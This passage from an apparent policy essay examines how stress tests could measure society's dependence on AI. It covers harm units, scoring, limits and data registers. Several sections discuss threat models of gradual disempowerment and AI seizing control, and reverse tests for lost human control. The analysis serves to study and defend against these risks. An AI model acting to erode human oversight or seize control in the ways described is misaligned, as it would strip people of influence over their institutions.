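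This measure treats a million people who wait one hour as equal to a thousand people who wait a thousand hours (about six weeks). Most of the million would barely notice the wait, while some of the thousand might be unable to pay their rent. Counting only the people who wait longer than some limit, such as two weeks, would partly fix this.

The score also depends on which people the authority counts. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends separately counting the decisions that AI influenced, those that a fault affected, those that harmed someone, and the harm beyond what would have happened otherwise. Suppose AI influences 8,000 of the agency's decisions in a day. A faulty update affects 800 of them, and the agency wrongly refuses 100 people. If staff working alone would have wrongly refused 60, the update and the AI together added 40. A newspaper could truthfully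 report 8,000, 800, 100 or 40, so the authority has to state in advance which number the test will use.

Health researchers use a unit that also covers severity, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which equals one lost year of healthy life. They multiply the years people live with an illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lose by dying early. A missed cancer that shortens a life by 12 years counts as 12 DALYs, and ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 count as 2.

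The World Health Organization uses DALYs to compare diseases as different as malaria and depression, so they provide a common unit for health harms, much as money does for losses in a bank stress test. They still contain value judgements. The original version gave a year of a young adult's life more weight than a year of a child's, though researchers later dropped this weighting. DALYs also work poorly outside health. If an AI system unfairly rejects someone for a job, researchers could count any depression that follows, but they would miss the injustice to someone who stays healthy.

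Electricity planners estimate the expected number of hours a year in which supply will fall short, and the value of lost load, which is what a missing megawatt-hour is worth to customers. It pays to add power stations until one more megawatt costs as much as the shortages it would prevent. If a megawatt of capacity costs C a year and a missing megawatt-hour is worth V, the best number of shortfall hours a year is C/V. In 2013 British officials used about £47,000 for C and £17,000 for V, which gives 2.8 hours, and set the standard at three hours a year.

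The agency could use the same reasoning to decide how many officers to keep in practice at working without AI. Suppose it costs £2,000 a year to keep one officer able to decide 50 claims a day without AI, and each prompt decision is worth £20 to the claimant. The officer is then worth £1,000 on each day of an outage, and the training is worth its cost if the agency expects at least two such days a year.

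The expectation is the weak point, because nobody has records of long AI outages like the records grid operators have of power station outages. A single value per claim is also too simple, because an extra day's wait matters little at first but a great deal once someone's savings have run out.

### Scores out of five

Governments often give up on a common unit and use scores. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers dangers from floods to terrorist attacks. Officials write a reasonable worst case for each one and score it from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The bands for three of the indicators are:

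| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials then combine the scores into one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a "digital resilience failure" like the one in July 2024 with an overall impact of 4. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a cyberattack on water infrastructure is rated "moderate", or 3.

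Combining scores is harder to justify than giving them. Suppose a panel scores two AI failures from 0 to 10. Outcome X is an outage that stops benefit decisions for two weeks. Outcome Y is a faulty update that leads the agency to unfairly refuse disabled claimants while everyone else gets a quick decision.

| | Service loss | Loss of rights | Total, equal weights | Total, rights count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
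| X | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Y | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

X is worse with equal weights, but Y is worse when rights have double weight. The ranking changes when rights count for 1.25 times as much as service. Equal weights are as much a choice as any others.

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, adding the scores would be unsound. The scores are ordinal, so they only rank outcomes by severity. A 6 for loss of rights is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is three times as bad, or that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. The panel could just as well have numbered its levels so that Y's loss of rights scored 8 and X's still scored 2. The levels would be in the same order, but Y's total would rise to 11, making Y worse than X even though the weights were still equal and the facts had not changed.

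If an official averaged the risk register's scores for deaths and cost, the implied value of a death would vary widely. Each step up the scale multiplies deaths by about five and cost by ten. An event that kills 40 people instead of 8 scores one point higher for deaths, and a fall in cost from £10 billion to £1 billion would cancel that point. This values the 32 extra deaths at £9 billion, or about £280 million each. An event that kills 1,000 people instead of 200 also scores one point higher, but a fall in cost from £10 million to £1 million would cancel it, which values the 800 extra deaths at about £11,000 each.

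The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* gave overall impact as the mean of five scores. The 2025 register does not explain how officials combine the scores. The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests that the highest scores now count most.

Using only the highest score would avoid adding scores together, but a 4 for public outrage would still count as much as a 4 for deaths. An event that scored 4 on one dimension would also tie with an event that scored 4 on all seven. Because the top band has no upper limit, 1,001 deaths and 100,000 deaths get the same score.

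These scores are still useful for deciding which dangers need a plan, which is the register's purpose. They are much less suitable as a hurdle, because a supervisor can't subtract a score of 3 from capital as it would a monetary loss.

### Separate limits and no total

A test can avoid weights by setting a limit for each harm and requiring the system to meet all of them. Air-quality laws, for example, set separate limits for nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, so a city can't make up for too much of one by having little of the other. Nagaraj and Lee propose the same approach for AI agents and add a hard limit on irreversible catastrophes, which good results elsewhere cannot offset.

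The benefits agency might have to keep its backlog below 60,000 and wrongly refuse no more than 2% of claimants. Each limit has its own unit and buffer. Limits work even with ordinal scores, because a limit depends only on the order of the scores. If the panel allowed no more than 7 for service loss and 5 for loss of rights, X would fail on service and Y on rights. Renumbering the levels and the limits together would not change either result.

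But separate limits cannot show whether X or Y is worse. And an agency just inside every limit passes, while one that is slightly over a single limit but excellent otherwise fails, though most claimants might prefer the second.

### Does the analogy need a price?

A critic could say that bank stress tests work because they end in one number. Without a common measure, the critic would argue, a test of dependence on AI could have no overall pass mark and would be a set of opinions labelled a stress test.

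No one has a defensible way to calculate a single capital ratio for society, and any ratio an authority published would mostly reflect the weights it chose. But the British tests of payment services already work without a common measure. Regulators set a limit for a particular service and don't try to add a late payment to a lost insurance claim. A test of dependence on AI could likewise set separate limits for ambulances, benefits and blood tests.

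The harder objection is that someone must still weigh the harms when allocating money. If repairing the control room's fallback and the agency's would cost £5 million each, and the government has only £5 million, whoever chooses has decided that one harm matters more. This is true, but that decision is better made in a budget than in a formula, because people can see who made it. The testers could help by reporting the weight at which the choice would change. Asking a minister whether loss of rights matters at least 1.25 times as much as loss of service is clearer than presenting totals of 10 and 9.

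### Who should set the limits

Nagaraj and Lee would have a company give each limit an owner. The finance department would set the limit on lost money, and the security chief would set the limit on leaked data. Only a committee responsible for the whole company could trade one against the other. The board, lawyers or a regulator would set the hard limit.

A country has institutions that can set some of these limits. A health authority can decide how long callers may wait for an ambulance, and courts can rule that an agency may not discriminate against disabled people, no matter how short its queue is. The closest equivalent to the committee is probably an elected government answerable to parliament. Technical staff should estimate how many people an outage would harm, but technical expertise cannot determine how many wrongful refusals a shorter queue is worth. The agency and its AI supplier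 should not be the only ones setting limits that they have to meet.

Public bodies sometimes set such numbers openly. For many years NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, generally recommended those that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of life in full health. Companies and patients knew the limit and could argue about it. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise it by £5,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States. The higher limit may be reasonable, but it is strange to set the value of a year of life in a trade negotiation.

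The people who would bear the harm should have a say, especially if there are few of them. British officials collect evidence on how each danger would affect vulnerable groups, but they describe it in words and leave it out of the overall score. A limit for the worst-affected group would give that evidence more weight. If the agency wrongly refused 1% of all claimants but 15% of disabled claimants, it would meet an overall limit of 2% but exceed any limit below 15% for disabled claimants.

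### Harms without a unit

Some harms don't even have an agreed unit. Suppose voters come to rely on AI to tell them whether a news story is true or a policy would work, and get worse at judging for themselves. Researchers could give people an AI-written summary with a planted error and measure what share of them notice it. But nobody knows how much harm a fall of one percentage point in that share would do. A fall might be harmless if the AI had become so accurate that checking it was a waste of time.

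An older version of the British method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, includes a scale for public outrage. That scale would be a particularly bad substitute because people who have stopped noticing errors may be less outraged by them, and the score would then improve as the harm grew.

That older method scored slow dangers by how much they would increase over a set period. The government now leaves these dangers, among which it counts climate change and the evolving impact of AI, out of the register because it finds the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for them. It instead assesses them separately, using methods for thinking about possible futures and how systems interact.

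An authority could treat public judgement similarly and still measure it numerically, by repeating the planted-error exercise every two years with summaries of equal difficulty. If the share of people who noticed the error fell from 60% to 40%, the authority would have good reason to find out why, even though no one could say how many missed appointments that drop equalled.

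## Harm that occurs while the AI keeps working

People could get steadily worse at noticing errors in AI summaries even if no AI system breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm of this kind could affect a whole society through "gradual disempowerment", in which people permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if every AI system does what its users ask. A test that switches the AI off might miss such harm altogether.

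### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, which gives those in charge a reason to treat them decently between elections. A government, for example, needs workers to pay taxes, clerks to run its offices and soldiers to fight for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

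The evidence is mostly historical. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers often expanded schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. The rulers of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes, need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else.

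The next premise is that AI reduces this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI might eventually do almost all mental work, including any new kinds that arise. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would then be in much the same position as the ruler of an oil state.

Competition pushes institutions in this direction even if nobody wants the result. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will soon do translators' work, fewer train as translators, and employers have to use AI sooner.

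Finally, losses in one area make losses in others more likely. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they have less political influence because they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

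In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise for a time and then collapse before machines can do every task. Rising wages would therefore not prove that people are safe, just as rising bank equity during a boom does not prove that banks are safe.

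People may keep their political influence even when their labour isn't needed. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy. Pensioners in rich countries mostly don't work, yet politicians compete for their votes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners vote in countries that still rely on other people's work. These cases show that good institutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs, though this hasn't been tested in a country where almost nobody's labour is needed.

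### Slow build-up, with or without a trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when an extremely capable AI system seizes control. An accumulative catastrophe develops as many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes a collapse.

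Her main example is set in 2040. By then, AI has spread false information, made household devices easy to hack, destroyed many jobs and helped governments watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. In her account, the damage spreads so far because the earlier harms have left society fragile.

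A stress test suits this kind of risk quite well. The attack is a shock that supervisors could put into a scenario, and the fragile society resembles the unstable financial system that Borio and Drehmann describe. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they found, as financial regulators do when they track systemic risk. Gradual disempowerment is harder to test for because it needs no final shock.

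Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her account. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere, though the same example could support the critics, since most of those economies recovered. The second is that accumulating harms are too complex to predict. She replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them closely. That may be true, but she does not say where the dangerous thresholds lie, which a monitoring body would need to know.

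### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose jobs or freedom often organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects countries to diverge rather than follow a single worldwide decline, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly.

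Predictions can also change what happens. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A warning about AI could instead prevent the predicted harm by leading people to restrict the technology. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss protest and revolution, arguing that governments could use AI to predict unrest and stop it early, and that a strike loses its force once AI can do the strikers' work. The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička, since he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A better example is the 2023 strike by American film and television writers, who stopped work for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. However, the studios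 still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. If people resist while employers and governments still need them, Jedlička is probably right that events will change course. If the benefits of AI keep most people content until their work no longer matters, resistance may come too late. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He also warns that societies' past success in correcting themselves does not guarantee future success. He gives no way to estimate which outcome is more likely, so an erosion scenario should include one version with strikes and new laws and one without.

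Other researchers question whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger, similarly, chooses the destination and leaves the flying to the pilot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) treats deference to AI as harmless in itself but disempowering if, for example, it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to make value judgements that are not really their own. A simple count of the decisions AI makes would therefore be a poor measure of how much influence people have lost.

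Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter standard, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. By this definition, a country could let AI run most of its public services and still be in control, provided people could change the arrangement.

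### Passing every test while losing influence

Suppose the benefits agency keeps its 100 trained officers and passes the ten-day test every year. Meanwhile, AI starts to draft the rules on who qualifies, advise the minister on policy and decide appeals. The rules become so long that neither claimants nor members of parliament can follow them. Every AI system follows its instructions, and the agency processes claims faster than ever. Claimants have lost nearly all their say, but the agency still does as well on the test as it did at the start.

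Harm that occurs while the AI keeps working is a more serious problem for the stress-test model than the lack of a common price. Without a shock, a test has no loss to compare with a buffer. A more severe scenario would not help, because testers would learn no more about who writes the rules from a month without AI than from ten days.

The best reply is that being able to manage without AI also allows people to refuse it. Suppose the agency's AI supplier demands a higher price, and moving to another supplier would take six months. If officers could handle urgent claims by hand for those six months at an extra cost of £10 million, the agency would reject any demand above £10 million. If they couldn't, and the disruption would cost £200 million, the supplier could demand almost £200 million. It could also refuse to correct an unfair rule. A withdrawal scenario that lasts as long as it takes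 to change supplier therefore measures part of the agency's bargaining power.

That is the agency's power over its supplier, but the gradual disempowerment argument is mostly about people's power over institutions like the agency. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such institutions will be able to operate without people, while a withdrawal scenario tests only whether the agency can operate without AI.

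A companion test could remove the people instead. Supervisors would estimate how much of the agency's work would continue if all its staff went on strike for a month.

| | Agency needs its staff | Agency can run without its staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency can run without AI** | It survives an outage, and a strike has force | It survives an outage, but managers could ignore a strike |
| **Agency needs AI** | An outage stops the service, and a strike has force | An outage stops the service, and managers could ignore a strike |

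The ordinary withdrawal test gives the same good result for both cases in the top row, although staff have much less influence in the right-hand case. For a whole country, the equivalent might be to estimate how long the government could pay its bills if people stopped working and paying tax. One danger is that a government could use the results to plan how to defeat a strike. Such tests would also be of little use for assessing the influence of claimants, which comes mainly from votes and legal rights.

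### When people could go back but don't

Being able to work without AI gives people little power if they lack the authority to do it. An officer may see that the AI has misjudged a claim and know how to decide it correctly, but not be allowed to overrule the AI. The agency would still pass the ten-day test, because in that scenario managers order officers to take over. A better test would also check who can give that order, and whether a claimant or a court can force them to give it.

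Incentives can be just as great an obstacle. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to claim back benefits, often assuming that people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The scheme could then demand repayment of money the person had been entitled to. Officials knew how to check such cases properly because they had previously done so with employers. But the government expected the scheme to save money, and it wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

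Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. Claimants and their lawyers challenged it in court, and the government eventually stopped using the method and repaid the money. The case offers some support to Jedlička as well, because people reversed a harmful system. But the reversal took years and required courts that could still understand the calculation.

Competition creates a similar problem for companies. Suppose each of five insurers could go back to having people assess claims, but its prices would rise by 10%. An insurer that did this alone would lose customers, so none does, even though each would pass a withdrawal test. A law could require all five to switch back together. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. The researchers also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for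 preventing gradual disempowerment.

Sometimes people don't want to go back to human officers. If claimants can ask for an officer and only 2% do, the other 98% may be choosing sensibly, because the AI answers in a minute. The low figure alone doesn't show that people have lost influence. The agency could tell a random group of claimants how often the AI and the officers each make mistakes, and see whether they ask for an officer more often than other claimants do. If many more ask, the low figure partly reflected ignorance of the error rates.

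Conversely, people can sometimes control a technology they cannot do without. Rich countries could not manage for a month without electricity, yet their governments regulate power companies and often limit their prices. A good result in a withdrawal scenario is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to keep their influence. It is still useful evidence, especially about control over a foreign supplier, since a government's laws may have little force abroad.

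### Working back from lost control

A reverse stress test may suit this problem better, because it starts from the outcome and does not require a breakdown. For the benefits agency, supervisors could start from a future in which parliament changes the rules on disability benefit, but the agency's decisions stay the same and nobody can change them.

They would then list every way in which people might regain control and work out what would have to block each one.

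| Way to regain control | What could block it | How to check today |
|---|---|---|
| The minister orders the supplier to change the AI | Nobody in the ministry can tell whether it has complied | Make a small rule change and have people check 500 decisions |
| A court overturns the decisions | Judges rely on the same AI to explain the rules | Ask judges to decide sample cases without AI |
| The agency changes supplier | Its records work only with the present system | Move 1,000 claims to another supplier |
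| Officers decide claims by hand | Too few of them still know how | Run the ten-day test |
| Voters elect a new government | New ministers face all the same obstacles | Check the other four |

The ten-day test checks only one of the five routes. The agency is out of control only if all five are blocked, so supervisors should look for anything that could block several at once, such as a single AI model that advises the minister, explains the law to judges and decides the claims.

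Supervisors could not prove that a loss of control was irreversible because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. A practical test would need a substitute for irreversibility, such as being unable to change the agency's decisions within two years. Choosing the number of years would be a political judgement, much like choosing a tolerance for late payments.

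*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) works in the opposite direction, following a chain of events from a source of danger to the harm. For gradual loss of control, the source is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. The paper's more detailed flowchart, based on Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, ends with people who can't afford basic needs.

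A chain like this is useful for finding places to intervene. Chin observes that acting at the start would be hard because people want capable AI, so most measures, such as support for those who lose their jobs, would have to come later. But he gives no probabilities, and accepts that the chain is only one of many possible routes. The chain also runs mainly through jobs and income, yet the benefits agency could escape parliament's control while everyone still had a job. Supervisors are more likely to find that possibility if they work backwards.

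His historical comparison is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by almost $1 trillion. The crash shows that a technology adopted over years can cause sudden trouble. But it fits Kasirzadeh's account better than gradual disempowerment, because there was a trigger and a visible failure, and prices rebounded within half an hour.

### An assessor that needs AI, and no lender

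A bank supervisor does not need the bank it is testing to run the test, but an authority assessing dependence on AI might well use AI to write scenarios, read thousands of submissions and check decisions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems' decisions may become too complex for people to review without still more AI.

Suppose the agency's AI wrongly refuses 100 of 5,000 claims, or 2%, and the limit is 1%. An assessor whose AI has different weaknesses might find 80 of these errors and report 1.6%, so the agency would fail. If the assessor uses the same model as the agency, it might find only ten and report 0.2%, so the agency would pass. Planted errors could reveal that the assessor is missing mistakes, but people would have to write them, because a model is unlikely to invent mistakes of a kind it can't recognise.

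In 2009, bank supervisors relied partly on the banks' own figures but could check them independently. An authority that assesses AI risk should likewise keep enough skilled people to repeat part of each test by hand. It should also take part in the withdrawal scenario, since it would be of little use during an outage if it couldn't work without AI.

The other difference is that an agency short of experienced staff is harder to rescue than a bank short of cash. When depositors panic, even a sound bank can run out of cash. The central bank, acting as lender of last resort, can lend it more within hours because central banks can create money. Nobody can produce 100 experienced benefits officers that quickly. Neighbouring agencies could lend a few, but only if they had kept their own officers in practice.

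A government could require the supplier to leave a copy of the AI model with a trusted third party and reserve enough computers to run it. If the supplier went bankrupt or withdrew, the agency could then restart the service within days. This would be the closest equivalent to an emergency loan, but it would not restore the officers' skills or help claimants who had lost their say while the AI was working.

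In principle, human officers' authority is easier to restore than their skill. Parliament could pass a law in a week giving every claimant the right to a decision by a human officer, but the law would have little effect if the agency had no officers left who knew how to make one.

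## The data a test would need

A government could foresee a shortage of experienced officers at its benefits agency only if somebody counted them. Bank supervisors can run a stress test within months because banks already send them detailed records of loans and trades, but no authority has comparable records of dependence on AI.

### What banks report

The test of the invented bank assumed losses of 8% on its mortgages. To estimate such a figure, economists need details of individual loans. Suppose banks A and B each have $600 million of mortgages. A's borrowers owe 60% of what their houses are worth, and B's owe 95%. If house prices fall by 30%, a $100,000 house drops to $70,000. That still covers a $60,000 loan from A, but is $25,000 less than a $95,000 loan from B. A supervisor who saw only the totals would think the two banks were equally safe.

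Large American banks supply these details on a set of forms called the FR Y-14. Every month they report individual mortgages and credit card accounts, including borrowers' credit scores and late payments. Every quarter they report business loans of $1 million or more.

The euro area's equivalent for business lending is AnaCredit. Since September 2018, banks have reported every month on their loans to any company or other organisation that owes them at least €25,000. Because the banks use common codes for borrowers, the European Central Bank can see when six banks in four countries have lent to the same company, even if none of the six knows about the others' loans.

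Firms that trade shares or bonds in the EU must also report each trade to supervisors by the end of the next working day, and say whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. These reports are one of the few official records of decisions made by machines. However, each firm makes up its own identification code for its algorithm, so the reports don't show whether two firms bought the same software.

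Such data take years to become reliable. TradeInformer's *ESMA says data quality improving across major reporting regimes* reports that the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found improvements in several sets of reports in the sixth edition of its review. ESMA (2026) describes data quality and data use as supporting each other, which makes sense because a supervisor who relies on a figure is more likely to notice when it is wrong. The first records of AI dependence would probably be poor too, and they might stay poor unless someone used them in tests.

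### What nobody could see when Lehman failed

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. It consisted of nearly 3,000 legal entities, and firms that had dealt with it often recorded the same entity under different names. Many of these firms could not quickly add up what Lehman owed them. Supervisors had no central record showing who stood to lose most.

Ignorance made the panic worse. Some commentators feared that sellers of insurance against Lehman's default would have to pay out $400 billion. After the firms offset what they owed one another, they paid $5.2 billion.

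One result was the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation the same way in every country. Another was the G20's Data Gaps Initiative, in which the largest economies agreed to collect better and more comparable financial statistics. Both took a long time, even though governments had just lived through a crisis and banks already kept computer records of their contracts.

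| Reform | Start | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier | G20 leaders backed the idea in 2011 | The EU made it a condition of most securities trading in 2018 |
| Central records of derivatives | G20 leaders agreed on them in 2009 | EU reporting began in 2014 |
| AnaCredit | The European Central Bank began work in 2011 | Banks began reporting in 2018 |
| Data Gaps Initiative | The IMF and the Financial Stability Board made 20 recommendations in 2009 | A second phase ended in 2021, and a third began in 2022 |

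An authority that began to record AI dependence today could use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) to identify suppliers, but it would still need a common code for models. Without one, three hospitals using the same model might record it differently, one by the model's name, another by the name of the product built on it, and a third by the name of the company that sold the product.

### The EU's register of technology suppliers

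The closest existing record is the register of information that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires. The Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology, in 15 linked tables. The main fields are:

| Subject | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Contract | Reference number, start and end dates, yearly cost, notice period |
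| Supplier | Identifier, country, parent company |
| Service | Type of service, where the supplier stores and processes data |
| Business function | Whether it is critical, how soon it must recover, how much it relies on the service |
| Replacement | How hard the supplier is to replace, whether an exit plan exists, possible alternatives |

Firms also list subcontractors, but only those that matter to a service behind a critical or important function, and rank each by its place in the supply chain. If a bank buys fraud-detection software from company S, which rents a model from company M, which runs on computers owned by company C, then S has rank 1, M rank 2 and C rank 3. An authority that combined many banks' registers could find every bank that relied on C, including those with no direct contract.

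The EU authorities held a trial in 2024 using nearly 1,000 registers. Vixio's *EU Authorities Signal DORA Reporting Progress On Track* reports 235,000 failed checks across more than nine million data points, or about 2.5%, but only 6.5% of the registers passed every check. Even one wrong identifier can make a shared supplier look like two separate ones.

The first official collection followed in the spring of 2025. AFME, which represents large banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, says its members consistently named the register as one of the hardest parts of the Act, complaining that it had too many fields and had to serve several purposes. The authorities still used the registers that year to choose 19 critical suppliers, as Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* describes.

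The register would still be a poor basis for a test of AI dependence. It has no field for a model or its version, and its list of service types has no separate entry for AI. Firms state whether they have an exit plan, but not whether they have tried it. This omission matters because ECB (2026) found that some banks were behind on their plans for keeping services going.

Under the same Act, firms must report major technology incidents. There were 3,383 for 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that about 15% of notified incidents had no final report in time for the analysis, and that the cost figures were especially unreliable. Incident reports would be more useful alongside the register, because if 200 banks reported an outage on one morning, an authority could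 check which supplier they had in common.

### What British regulators collect

Britain will have a similar system from 18 March 2027. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) and the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) will require financial firms to report serious operational incidents. (The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.) Firms covered by the rules on suppliers must also tell regulators about new or significantly changed arrangements with important suppliers and submit a register of these arrangements every year, as A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* explains.

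The FCA also says firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and to know whether they rely on a single model. But its October guidance creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), so the FCA may not routinely see what firms find.

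The best British data on AI in finance come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA have run since 2019, most recently published in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Different firms answered and the questions changed, so adoption may not have risen by 11 points. Most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms.

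Several of those results concern firms' dependence on outside suppliers. Suppliers provided 39% of AI systems, but 53% of the ones firms considered most important. For these systems, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems they had bought. Many considered their cloud suppliers critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan.

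The three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest model suppliers for 54%. In 2024 the figures were 73% and 44%, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). A tester could not calculate the effect of one supplier's failure from these figures, because each combines the shares of three suppliers. The 54% could be 18% for each supplier, or 50% for one and 2% for each of the others. Each relationship also counts once, whether a bank uses the model to edit emails or to approve every loan.

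The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents its results anonymously and in groups. This probably makes firms more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from finding out which firms share a supplier.

Outside finance, officials know less. The MP Chi Onwurah said that British officials "don't know the exact level of dependence" on Amazon and Microsoft, The Straits Times reports. Her committee estimates that the government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services, but spending is a poor guide to dependence. The tax authority's ten-year, £473 million contract with Amazon averages £47 million a year, about 5% of that total, but losing the service that manages the country's tax data could do damage far out of proportion to that share.

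In *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade asks businesses how important their AI is. The answers would not supply the missing data either, because a business might truthfully call its AI very important and still manage well without it for a month.

### A minimum record

An authority could begin by collecting eight fields of data for each important use of AI. The table shows them for the benefits agency after its best officers have left.

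| Field | The agency's entry | What a tester can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Benefit claims: 10,000 a day, with a tolerated backlog of 60,000 | Staff must be able to handle 40% of claims in a ten-day outage |
| Task | Reads every claim and recommends a decision | How much of the service would stop with the AI |
| Model and version | Model M, version 4.2, inside software from company S | Who else might make the same errors |
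| Host | Cloud company C | Who else would lose service at the same time |
| Degree of autonomy | Decides 6,000 simple claims a day alone; officers approve the rest | If an update made 2% of decisions wrong, 120 errors a day would reach claimants unchecked |
| Substitute | Another supplier, after six months' work | How long a withdrawal to test, and who else is counting on that supplier |
| Tested fallback | 75 officers decided 3,000 claims in a day, 10% of them wrongly | With that error rate, the agency needs about 4,400 a day, so it is 1,400 short |
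| Date of last test | 12 May 2025 | Whether to believe the fallback figure |

If eight of the 75 officers have left since May 2025, the remaining 67 could decide only about 2,700 claims a day, even if they have forgotten nothing.

The records become more valuable when an authority combines them. Suppose ten agencies each receive 10,000 claims a day, and all ten say in a survey that they use AI. From those answers alone, the authority can't tell whether an outage would delay none of the 100,000 claims or all of them. The agencies' records show that six use model M. Four of these can decide 5,000 claims a day by hand, and two can decide only 1,000. If M's developer withdrew it, the six agencies together would fall behind by 38,000 claims a day.

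Eight fields would not be enough to trace how a failure spreads. A clinic that uses no AI would have nothing to record, even if it relied on a laboratory that could not work without AI. Organisations would also have to list the outside services they can't do without, as banks do with their subcontractors. To learn anything about people's influence over the AI, the authority would also need a field for who has the power to overrule it.

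### Gaps, costs and secrets

Managers can't record AI use they don't know about. For example, an officer who finds the agency's system slow might paste claims into a chatbot on her own phone. If managers punish this, staff will hide it. An anonymous survey would give a rough idea of how common it is, and a drill that blocked all AI tools would show how much it matters.

Some organisations use AI without having decided to. A supplier might add an AI model to a GP surgery's appointment software in a routine update, and the surgery might never learn that it depends on one. The supplier knows, so the simplest remedy is to require suppliers to tell customers which models their products contain.

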